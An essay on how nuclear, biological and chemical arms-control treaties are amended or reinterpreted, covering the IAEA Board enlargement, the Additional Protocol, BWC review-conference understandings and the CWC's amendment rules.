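Any member may propose an amendment under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, which is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Director General must send the text to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference, their annual meeting, considers it. The Board of Governors may comment on the proposal but cannot stop it. The General Conference approves it by two thirds of the members present and voting, so an abstention does not count as a vote against, unlike under Article 108 of the UN Charter.

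Two thirds of all members must then ratify the amendment ("accept" it, in the Statute's wording) under their own constitutional procedures. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept an amendment may leave the Agency by giving written notice.

The Statute also gives the Board a small power to update it without an amendment. Article XX lists the nuclear materials the Agency's rules cover, mainly uranium and plutonium, and lets the Board add others by majority vote. But under the standard inspection agreement, an addition binds a state only if that state accepts it. The Board considered adding neptunium and americium, which could also fuel a bomb, but in 1999 it settled for voluntary monitoring instead.

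### Three enlargements that took effect

All three successful amendments changed the Board's membership. The Board carries out most of the Agency's functions, including deciding whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. Its members without nuclear weapons can also veto amendments to the NPT. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others by region.

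| Approved | Size of the Board | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | From 23 to 25 | February 1963 |
| 1970 | From 25 to 34 | June 1973 |
| 1984 | From 34 to 35 | 1989 or 1990 |
| 1999 | From 35 to 43 | Not in force |

Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, reconstructs the disputes from the Agency's archives. African and Middle Eastern governments believed that the Statute's negotiators had informally promised them two elected seats, but their second candidate lost the first election, in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats but at the same session again failed to elect an African state. As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part in its work with every right except a vote.

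The 1970 enlargement of the IAEA Board is the best evidence that the absence of a veto matters. The NPT had just given the Agency a much larger job, and non-nuclear states wanted a Board that reflected it. The members could not agree on how, so the Board sent five rival texts to the General Conference without recommending any. The Conference adopted the Western-backed one by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The Soviet Union had wanted a smaller Board and fewer permanent seats for Western Europe. It could have kept the old Board by refusing to ratify if the Statute had a rule like Article 108 of the UN Charter, but under Article XVIII it could not stop the amendment, which took effect within three years. IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1971) lists the required acceptances as 68 of 102 members.

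In 1984 the People's Republic of China joined the Agency, and the Board recommended an extra designated seat for it without any discussion. The amendment took more than five years to enter into force (the IAEA's legal office says 1989, Mayhew says 1990). Members all agreed on the change and did not wait for the ratifications, so China held a seat from 1984.

### The amendment of 1999

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan began the next campaign to enlarge the Board, proposing five more elected seats. Africa then had 23% of the Agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15% of the Board's seats. The United States, Canada and Britain doubted that a larger Board would work well. The proposers could have asked for a vote, and in 1978 Senegal reminded the General Conference that it had adopted the last enlargement by vote. But most governments wanted consensus, so each year the Conference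 sent the question back to the Board, which reported no agreement.

In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for allocating seats, based on factors including population, nuclear power capacity and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was sufficient. The only practical result was that the Board opened two of its committees to other members, which it could do on its own authority.

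The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), a Japanese proposal with a late Slovenian change, finally passed on 1 October 1999. It provides for a Board of 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. To enter into force, it needs the usual acceptance by two thirds of member states. The Board and the General Conference must also each approve, by 90% of those present and voting, a list that assigns every member state to one of eight geographical areas. Later changes to the list need the same majorities, and consensus within any area they affect.

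The condition came out of a dispute about Israel. The Statute lists the areas but does not assign states to them, and each group decides whom to admit. Kuwait, writing for the Arab members in 1998, said they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace. In 1999, according to an IAEA document, the chairman of the Board tried to settle the dispute by proposing the 90% majorities and the removal of a requirement that a country consent to its own placement.

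A 90% rule gives a veto to any small group that votes together. If all 35 Board members vote, four can defeat the list. If all 180 members vote in the General Conference, nineteen can, roughly the number of Arab members. The governments that negotiated the amendment added this veto, since Article XVIII names no veto holder.

In June 2025 the amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which makes 70. Of these, 41 date from roughly the first five years.

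The number of acceptances needed also keeps rising, because the threshold is two-thirds of the Agency's members and new members keep joining. In August 2007 the amendment had 47 acceptances and needed 96, so it was 49 short. Nineteen years later it has 70 and needs 120, so it is 50 short.

### The states without an area

In the meantime, some members belong to no area, so the General Conference cannot elect them to the Board. Kazakhstan told the other members in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. In August 2023 it circulated a list of 17 such states. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) describes it as the first such list in the Agency's history. Seven of the states are in South East Asia and the Pacific, including Fiji and Papua New Guinea. The others include Cambodia, Nepal, Bahrain, all five Central Asian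 republics and Israel.

That September the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. It could do no more, because no group is obliged to admit anyone. A Group of Friends of Arealess States then proposed which group each of the 17 might join, with Israel in Western Europe. The Friends also suggested that any group that had not answered an application should give the applicant one of its own seats, one time only. Neither idea gained support. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft of the full list existed, some said that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

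Just before the General Conference of September 2025, Kazakhstan forced a decision on whether it could join the Far East group by announcing that it would stand for the group's elected seat. Area groups normally agree among themselves whose turn it is for a seat, and the Far East group had chosen the Philippines. After negotiations on the conference floor, the members agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the group unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked to be considered separately, so that any objector would have to name it. The Philippines won the seat, and Kazakhstan joined the group.

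The silence procedure succeeded in two months after thirty years of applications had failed, though the threat of a contested election probably contributed as much. Twelve states still have no area.

### Why so few states have accepted

Another amendment suggests that the dispute over Israel is not the main reason for the delay. Also on 1 October 1999, the General Conference approved a change to Article XIV.A that would let the Agency budget for two years at a time instead of one (IAEA, *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut*, 2025). This change does not concern seats or areas. A 2023 General Conference decision describes two-year budgets as almost universal in the UN system.

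By June 2022, the budget amendment had 61 of the 117 acceptances it needed (IAEA 2022). A year earlier, the amendment to enlarge the Board had 62 of the 116 it needed and had gained none in two years (IAEA 2021). If opposition to the area list were the main obstacle, the budget amendment should have gained many more acceptances. The comparison is imperfect because some governments probably send both amendments to parliament together, so doubts about one delay the other. But neglect seems to explain more of the slow progress than opposition does.

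The list of acceptances supports this. China, India, Russia and the United States have not accepted the amendment, although the United States has defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board. More surprisingly, many of the states that would gain have not accepted it either. Of the five governments that started the campaign in 1977, only Libya and Pakistan have accepted. African states account for ten of the 70 acceptances and European states for about 40. Of the 17 states without an area, only Israel, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have accepted.

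The explanation is probably that a single acceptance achieves almost nothing. An African government that takes the amendment through its parliament gets, at best and many years later, a slightly better chance at a seat for which more than forty other countries compete. It loses nothing by not acting, and it will benefit anyway if enough others accept. South Korea had a better reason to hurry, because it could hope for one of the three designated seats that the amendment reserves for the Far East. It was the second state to accept, in February 2000, and in 2005 it complained that the others should not behave "indefinitely as though there were no agreement".

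Removing the veto is therefore not enough if each national legislature has to act and few gain from doing so. In a treaty with 180 members, 61 inactive states can block an amendment as effectively as a hostile permanent member can under the UN Charter. Inactive states are also harder to bargain with, because they have no objection to resolve.

Some members now argue that the 1999 amendment is out of date. Iran wants a complete rethink of what it calls a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of advanced states. Most of the states not assigned to an area want to bring the existing amendment into force, because the last negotiation took 22 years.

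### Physical protection: an amendment that reached two thirds

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, set standards for guarding civilian nuclear material only during international transport. In July 2005 the parties adopted by consensus an amendment that extended protection requirements to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also required them to criminalize nuclear smuggling and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, and to help one another recover stolen material. The convention still excluded military material.

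The amendment procedure resembles Article XVIII in some ways. Two thirds of the parties must adopt a text, two thirds must ratify it, and no state has a veto. But the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, and the others remain bound by the 1980 text.

The threshold rose here too, from 75 ratifications when the convention's 112 parties adopted the amendment to 102 by 2016, when the convention had 152 parties. Nicaragua provided the last ratification needed on 8 April 2016, and the amendment took effect a month later, nearly eleven years after its adoption.

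Governments wanted the amendment because they feared nuclear terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, but five years after adopting it, most had not ratified it. The main push to ratify came from the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of heads of government that President Obama began in Washington in 2010. Leaders brought national pledges and reported at the next summit on whether they had kept them. At Seoul in 2012 they set 2014 as a target for bringing the amendment into force. They missed it, but ratifications sped up, and the last one needed came a week after the final summit closed. The IAEA also helped smaller states draft the laws they needed.

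Even the United States, which led the campaign, ratified the amendment ten years after its adoption, because Congress did not pass the legislation to carry it out until June 2015. The Senate had approved the amendment in 2008.

The 2005 amendment may also have had an advantage over the enlargement of the Board because a state can benefit from it without waiting for others. A government that tightens the guard on its own reactors is safer whether or not anyone else ratifies, and it can announce the step at a summit, whereas a government that accepts a larger Board gains nothing until the 120th acceptance arrives. The two amendments differ so much in subject that nobody can separate the effect of this advantage from the effect of terrorism on politicians' attention. Still, they show that a two-thirds threshold can be reached when heads of government keep raising the matter with each other.

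The amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, and more than 130 of about 165 have done so. This split does less harm than it would in a ban, because one state's lax security does not release another from its duties, though thieves can still target the country with the weakest rules.

### The small quantities protocol

The IAEA's inspection rules are set out in agreements that each non-nuclear party to the NPT signs with the Agency, not in the treaty itself. These comprehensive safeguards agreements cover all of a party's nuclear material. ("Safeguards" is the Agency's word for its accounting and inspections.) The Board approves the standard text, so it can by majority vote change what new signatories must accept, but it cannot rewrite agreements already in force.

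Many countries have hardly any nuclear material. In 1974 the Agency drew up the small quantities protocol for them, a short addition to the agreement that suspended most of the inspection provisions. This reduced the work for both the states and the Agency, but a state under the protocol did not have to report its nuclear material, and inspectors could not verify that the amount was small. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the Board concluded in 2005 that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new standard text. The revised protocol restores the requirement for an initial report and the Agency's right to inspect, and it is not available to a state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one.

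States that already had the old protocol could switch by exchanging letters with the Agency, which many governments can do without asking parliament. The Agency has also put some pressure on them to switch by no longer drawing any conclusion about whether a state with the old text is keeping its nuclear material in peaceful use.

Most states have switched to the new text, but it has taken twenty years. The IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024, and the other 15 all had the old text. Bolivia, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched that year. The IAEA (2025) report for the twelve months to June 2025 also lists Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Zambia, which would leave about a dozen states with the old text. Most of these are small countries with little nuclear activity. An exchange of letters removes most of the legal work, but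 their foreign ministries have few officials to spare for writing the letter.

Saudi Arabia was a more serious case. It kept the old protocol while it built a research reactor and planned nuclear power stations, so inspectors had the least access just as its programme was growing. It gave up the protocol altogether in 2024. The Board had recognised the problem in 2005 but could not impose the solution.

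### The Additional Protocol

Iraq exposed a larger gap. Comprehensive safeguards agreements gave the Agency the right to verify all of a state's nuclear material, but in practice its routine inspections covered only what the state declared. Iraq was an NPT party with such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it at the same site as facilities the Agency had been inspecting for years.

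The Agency first used its existing legal authority. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that it could order special inspections at undeclared sites, and asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors also began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment, at places they already had the right to enter.

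The Agency needed states' consent for access to other places. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and on everything from its uranium mines to its nuclear waste. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

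Each state concludes its own protocol, so entry into force does not depend on a threshold number of ratifications. Australia's protocol took effect in December 1997, seven months after the Board approved the model. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows how much the domestic step can vary. Angola's protocol entered into force on the day it was signed. Austria signed in September 1998, but its protocol did not enter into force until April 2004, when all the European Union's members had completed their procedures. Algeria obtained the Board's approval in 2004 and signed in 2018, but its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024.

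By then 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The protocol lets the Agency look for undeclared material, and for 75 of these states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The Agency can reduce routine inspections in a state once it reaches this conclusion. For another 61 it could vouch only for declared material, because its evaluations were still going on. Judging by these figures, 14 of the 15 states with an old small quantities protocol had no Additional Protocol either.

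Some of the 45 states without one matter a good deal. At the end of 2024 they included:

- Brazil and Argentina, which have enrichment technology and inspect each other through a joint agency. Brazil has also argued that non-nuclear states should not take on more duties while the nuclear powers neglect disarmament.
- Egypt, which objects to further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT.
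- Saudi Arabia and Syria. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its agreement over a destroyed building that was very likely a secret reactor.
- Iran, which signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006. It applied it again from 2016, under the nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in 2021.

A voluntary rule therefore tends to miss the states that most need inspecting. Those states can also withdraw from it. In 2007 Iran suspended its acceptance of the Board's rule on early notice of new facilities. The Agency replied that a state could not do so unilaterally, and neither side changed its position.

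Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that there was no alternative. An amendment under Article VIII of the NPT would have required ratification by about thirty specific states, which might have included Egypt or Brazil. By that comparison, 137 protocols in 27 years is a great deal of updating. States new to safeguards also tend to accept all the current instruments, as Timor-Leste did in 2024–25 with a safeguards agreement, the revised small quantities protocol and an Additional Protocol.

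States have been slow to make the protocol compulsory through other treaties. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires its non-nuclear parties to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and to keep any stronger safeguards they already had, but it does not require an Additional Protocol from a state that has none. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* urges every state to bring both into force.

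### Rules from suppliers and from the Security Council

A group of states can also change the rules for others by changing its export conditions. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines list equipment that members should export only on certain conditions. Members can revise the guidelines by consensus, without ratification, because they are not a treaty, and each member puts them into its own export law. After the discovery in Iraq, members added items with both civilian and military uses, and the condition on full inspections that the NPT's 1995 conference later endorsed.

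The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines change faster than any nuclear treaty, and they affect countries that never agreed to them. Governments outside the 48-member group cannot vote on the conditions under which they may buy a reactor, although the NPT promises non-nuclear parties access to peaceful nuclear technology. Critics, mainly in developing countries, call the group a cartel and point to its 2008 decision to exempt India from the requirement that buyers accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

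When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, it wanted buyers to have an Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil, both members, obtained wording that accepts their joint inspection system instead. India has promised to follow the group's guidelines but has no part in writing them, because China and some other members have refused to admit it.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Existing treaties barely covered private dealers. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the related materials and exports. It bound all 191 UN members at once, without ratification, about seven months after President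 Bush had proposed it. The amendment on physical protection, which partly overlaps with the resolution, took nearly eleven years from adoption to entry into force.

Many governments objected to the method, in which fifteen states wrote general legislation for the rest and five of them could veto any later change. India, which was not on the Council, said it would not accept outside standards on matters within its own jurisdiction. Pakistan, a Council member, doubted that such an unrepresentative body should legislate for the world, but voted in favour. The drafters addressed some of these objections by stating that the resolution does not alter any state's rights or obligations under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

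The Council could impose the duty, but each state still had to pass laws against trafficking and set up export controls, and many have done so only in part. That work depended on the same national legislatures that have left the enlargement of the IAEA's Board unfinished since 1999.

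## The Biological Weapons Convention: a broad ban kept current by interpretation

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has an easier amendment clause than the nuclear treaties. No state holds a veto, a bare majority of the parties can bring a change into force, and a change binds only the states that accept it. Even so, the parties have never amended the treaty. They have had little need to change what it prohibits, because the drafters defined the prohibition by purpose, and review conferences have repeatedly agreed that it covers new science. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the parties could not create them through interpretation.

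### A ban defined by purpose

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the treaty has 189 parties and only 15 articles. In Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

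Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, meaning that the prohibition depends on why someone makes or holds a thing, not on whether it is on a list. The treaty lists no pathogens, and a flask of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in an arsenal.

Gene synthesis shows how the criterion copes with a technique the drafters did not have. In 1972 a weapons programme had to get its viruses from patients, animals or existing collections. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, working from the virus's published sequence. Suppose a government uses the same method to make a dangerous virus that no longer circulates, then grows it in bulk. Article I would apply as follows:

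1. The virus is a biological agent, however the government obtained it.
2. The government has produced and retained it, and Article I covers both acts.
3. A few millilitres might be justified for testing a vaccine. Several hundred litres, with no medical programme to use them, would not be, so the government has broken the treaty.

This reasoning applies regardless of the technique. A list of pathogens would also have covered the virus if it named it, but it could not name a virus that did not yet exist. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC's working group told delegates about reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Article I would cover such a virus as soon as somebody made it without a peaceful justification.

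In the Convention, the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" comes directly after "toxins", so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to living agents. The parties dealt with this at their review conferences. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) applies the phrase to agents, toxins and their components, "naturally or artificially created or altered".

### Iran's proposal to add "use"

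Article I does not mention using biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in war, and some governments saw the BWC as a complement that did not need to repeat the ban. But several states had reserved a right to retaliate in kind when they joined the Protocol.

The BWC Review Conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996) show that on the first day of the 1996 review conference, Iran's delegate asked for a special agenda item on an amendment his government had submitted. The amendment would have added "use" to Article I and to the treaty's title.

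Under Article XI, any party may propose an amendment, and once a majority of the parties have accepted it, it enters into force for those that have accepted. The others can accept it later, as the American non-profit NTI explains in its summary of the treaty. The BWC had nearly 140 parties in 1996, so an amendment would have needed about 70 acceptances then, compared with 95 today.

The clause does not explain how the parties should turn a proposal into an agreed text, and it provides for no conference, vote or deadline. According to the BWC Review Conference's *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*, a record of the committee debate, many delegations relied on the Vienna Convention's default procedure, which lets every party take part. Some wanted a special conference to decide, while one thought the amendment should pass only by consensus.

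Nobody defended the use of biological weapons. Supporters of the amendment argued that the drafters had clearly expected amendments, and that states could easily accept one that stated what the treaty already implied. Opponents worried that the amendment would invite others that might weaken the treaty, and that ratification and new national laws would be a burden.

Their best argument was that if 70 parties added "use" to the ban and 70 did not, the second group would appear to condone the use of biological weapons. A government in that group could also argue that the original text did not cover use, since otherwise the others would not have added the word. Because amendments bound only the states that accepted them, one meant to clarify the ban could have weakened it for everyone else.

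The conference instead stated its interpretation in a declaration, which reaffirmed that any use of biological agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". The reasoning is that a state can hardly use a weapon without first developing, acquiring or retaining it. A state that bombs another country's laboratory and releases pathogens it never held may be an exception in theory, but the reasoning covers every ordinary case. The conference also called reservations about retaliation "totally incompatible" with the BWC's ban and asked the states that still had them to withdraw them.

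The declaration encouraged the parties to send their views on Iran's amendment to the depositaries (the United States, Britain and Russia) and asked the depositaries to convene a conference if a majority wanted one. No such conference has met. Once the parties had agreed on the convention's meaning, most had little reason to spend years ratifying the amendment.

### Agreed understandings and their weight

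Article XII provides for conferences to review the treaty and requires them to consider new scientific developments. Delegates review each article in turn and adopt a declaration by consensus, usually repeating earlier language and adding to it. Some had worried that the treaty might not cover advances in biology made after it entered into force in 1975, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Review Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Concludes* (1996). The 1996 declaration applied Article I to genetic engineering and to any applications of genome studies. The text put before the BWC Review Conference (2011) was broader, covering the life sciences and any other relevant field of science.

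| Subject | Article I | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Does not mention it | Effectively a violation (1996) |
| Artificial agents | Unclear for living agents | Covered, along with components (1996) |
| Agents that harm only plants or animals | Does not mention them | Covered (1996) |
| Open-air release of pathogens in experiments | Does not mention it | Prohibited without a peaceful justification (1996) |
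| Later science | Does not mention it | Covered in the life sciences and other relevant fields (2011) |

As with the NPT's review conferences, these understandings count in interpreting the treaty even if they are not legally binding. The International Law Commission notes that conflicting positions rule out an agreement, but only on the point in dispute and for as long as the dispute lasts. In the 1996 debate, one delegation said the retaliation reservations raised doubts about whether the BWC banned use at all. But no state objected to the declaration, so the parties did reach an agreement. The word "effectively" probably helped, because it let governments that wanted an amendment accept the interpretation without conceding that the text was clear.

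Most of these understandings confirmed a broad reading of the treaty and did not add duties. They prevented arguments governments might otherwise have made, but it is hard to show that any government gave up a project because of them. The Soviet Union joined the consensus on the declarations of 1980 and 1986 while running a large secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The parties agreed on what the treaty prohibited, but they had no reliable way to find out who was violating it.

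### The protocol that failed in 2001

A review conference can interpret the BWC's ban on making weapons, but it cannot turn that ban into a duty to admit foreign inspectors, because no article mentions them. The treaty provides for consultation between parties and for complaints to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. In 1986 the parties added confidence-building measures, under which governments exchange information each year on subjects such as their laboratories. In 1996 the review conference found that some states did not take part and others reported late or incompletely.

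The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War made the gap harder to ignore. A group of experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and in 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, President Clinton told the General Assembly in September 1996 that the treaty needed "the means to strengthen compliance".

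The result would have been a protocol, a separate treaty for BWC parties to join, so it did not require an amendment under Article XI. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the organisation the protocol would have created, whose inspectors would regularly visit declared facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. In early 2001 governments still disagreed about much of the draft, including the scope of the visits and whether the protocol should limit export controls. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, wrote a compromise text that spring.

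The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped.

The American objection had some force. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a programme can grow a large stock from a small sample shortly before it needs one, so inspectors might find nothing. Under a purpose-based ban, they would also have to judge intentions. The Ad Hoc Group had considered lists of agents and threshold quantities to give inspectors something definite to check. Supporters of the protocol, who did not claim that it would catch every violation, argued that regular visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that the alternative was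 no inspections at all.

The other governments still disputed so much of the text that they might not have agreed on it even if the United States had accepted it. But they could have taken it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear test-ban treaty did with theirs in 1996. Nobody did, probably because inspections seemed worth much less if they left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

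The dispute then spread to the review conference of December 2001. On the final morning, the chairman of the drafting committee released a draft declaration, which the Acronym Institute published with the disputed passages in bold. That day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference suspended its work for a year. When it resumed in 2002, delegates agreed on a programme of annual meetings but adopted no declaration. The parties did not agree on another full set of understandings until 2006. The dispute over inspections had interrupted interpretation too, because interpretation also depended on consensus.

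### The working group of 2023–2026

The parties returned to verification at their 2022 review conference and set up a working group to recommend measures to strengthen the treaty, possibly including legally binding ones. They stated that this did not affect the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which therefore still formally exists. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the decision. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and assistance to developing countries. It meets for fifteen days a year and decides by consensus.

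The review conference had urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the treaty entered into force. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft report in October 2025. Many of its recommendations on science and transparency were for voluntary measures, such as codes of conduct for scientists and a platform for states that choose to show others their laboratories. The group did not finish that December and added a session in February 2026, which made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

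By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The report is further from completion than this figure suggests, because all agreement is provisional until the group adopts the whole document. On the first day of the session, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had accepted in informal talks. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two states that had raised objections in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. The remaining disputes include trade sanctions and whether the bodies the report would create should themselves work by consensus.

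The United States raised questions in August about describing verification as legally binding. Eleven months earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system.

The draft would send verification to another working group, so the BWC will still have no inspectors even if delegates adopt the report at their last scheduled session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The treaty would gain a body of scientific advisers who report to the parties every year, and review conferences could use the advisers' reports to interpret the treaty with better evidence. The next review conference, in 2027, would have to approve the plan. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

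### Who judges the purpose

A rule defined by purpose needs fewer amendments than a list, but it gives more power to whoever interprets it. With a list, the drafters make most of the judgements in advance, and an outsider with a sample can check whether a substance is on it. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, someone has to decide in each case whether a peaceful purpose justifies the type and quantity of an agent or toxin, and the government that runs the laboratory decides first. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose-based rule with lists.

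In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. American officials considered this defensive and therefore lawful. Critics replied that Article I bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, even if the builder only wants to study them. The protocol that the United States had rejected six weeks earlier would have required states to declare information about their biodefence work.

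Russia made the opposite kind of claim in 2022, when it accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories that the American government described as public health facilities. A meeting of the BWC's parties reached no conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Russia and the United States accepted the same definition of a biological weapon, so clearer wording would not have settled the dispute. That would have required investigators whom both sides trusted, or an interpreter with the authority to decide. An AI guardian enforcing such a ban would have to fill that role.

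## The Chemical Weapons Convention: one procedure for amendments, another for technical changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as the biological treaty does, but it also lists chemicals for routine inspection. The drafters expected the inspection rules to need revising more often than the ban, so they wrote two procedures for changing the treaty. Any state party can veto an amendment to the main text. A technical change to an annex, such as adding a nerve agent to a list, needs no ratification, and no state can veto it.

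The treaty has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries it out through three bodies. Every party has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets each year. An Executive Council of 41 states meets more often. A Director-General runs the third body, the secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

### What the schedules do

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the Biological Weapons Convention's test of type, quantity and purpose to toxic chemicals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, and a water company can lawfully store tonnes of it, but a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon.

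The lists are called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* includes guidelines on the factors to weigh when placing a chemical in a schedule, and states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past weapons and their close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin |
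| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities | BZ, an incapacitating agent |
| 3 | Past weapons and other risky chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

A chemical's schedule determines how closely the OPCW monitors it. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state must normally declare a new Schedule 1 facility 180 days before it starts work, agree inspection terms with the OPCW and admit inspectors. It must also report each year on the facility's past and planned production. The duties for Schedule 3 are much lighter. In Britain, according to the national authority's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (UKNA, 2025), a site must declare its plans if it expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the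 coming year. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also be on a declared list, and inspectors can visit some of them.

Suppose a government laboratory invents a nerve agent that is not on any of the Convention's schedules. The Convention already bans making it as a weapon. Adding it to Schedule 1 would also require states to declare any facility that makes it for permitted purposes and give inspectors the right to inspect those facilities routinely.

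Listing a chemical has some effects beyond inspection. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and may not use them in ordinary industry or farming. Unless it is small enough to be exempt, a plant that has made a Schedule 1 chemical at any time since 1946 can count as a chemical weapons production facility, which its owner has to declare and then destroy or convert. The treaty also defines a riot control agent as a chemical "not listed in a Schedule", so listing a tear gas would take it out of that category. The ban on weapons stays the same, but an annex change can alter what a term in the main text covers.

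### Amendments: a majority in favour and nobody against

The first three paragraphs of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* govern amendments. With 193 parties, the procedure is as follows:

1. Any party may send a proposed text to the Director-General, who circulates it to all the others.
2. If at least a third of the parties (65) tell the Director-General within 30 days that they support further consideration, an Amendment Conference must meet. It follows directly after a regular session of the Conference, unless the states that asked for it want an earlier date, and it cannot meet within 60 days of the text's circulation.
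3. A majority of all the parties (97) must vote for the amendment, and no party may vote against it.
4. Every state that voted in favour must ratify.
5. Thirty days after the last of those ratifications, the amendment binds all 193 parties, including those that abstained or stayed away.

The limits on the date prevent a wait as long as the one before the test-ban conference of 1991.

The chairman of the negotiating committee explained the rest of the procedure in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Delegations thought that a security treaty should impose the same rules on everyone, so they wanted any amendment to take effect for all parties at once. But the treaty requires parties to pass national laws and affects rights that constitutions protect, and several states insisted that no amendment should take effect without their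 parliaments' approval. Requiring every party to ratify would have met both demands, but the chairman thought it would have made the treaty unamendable. The drafters therefore required ratification only from states that vote in favour, which means that a parliament has a say only if its government attends and votes.

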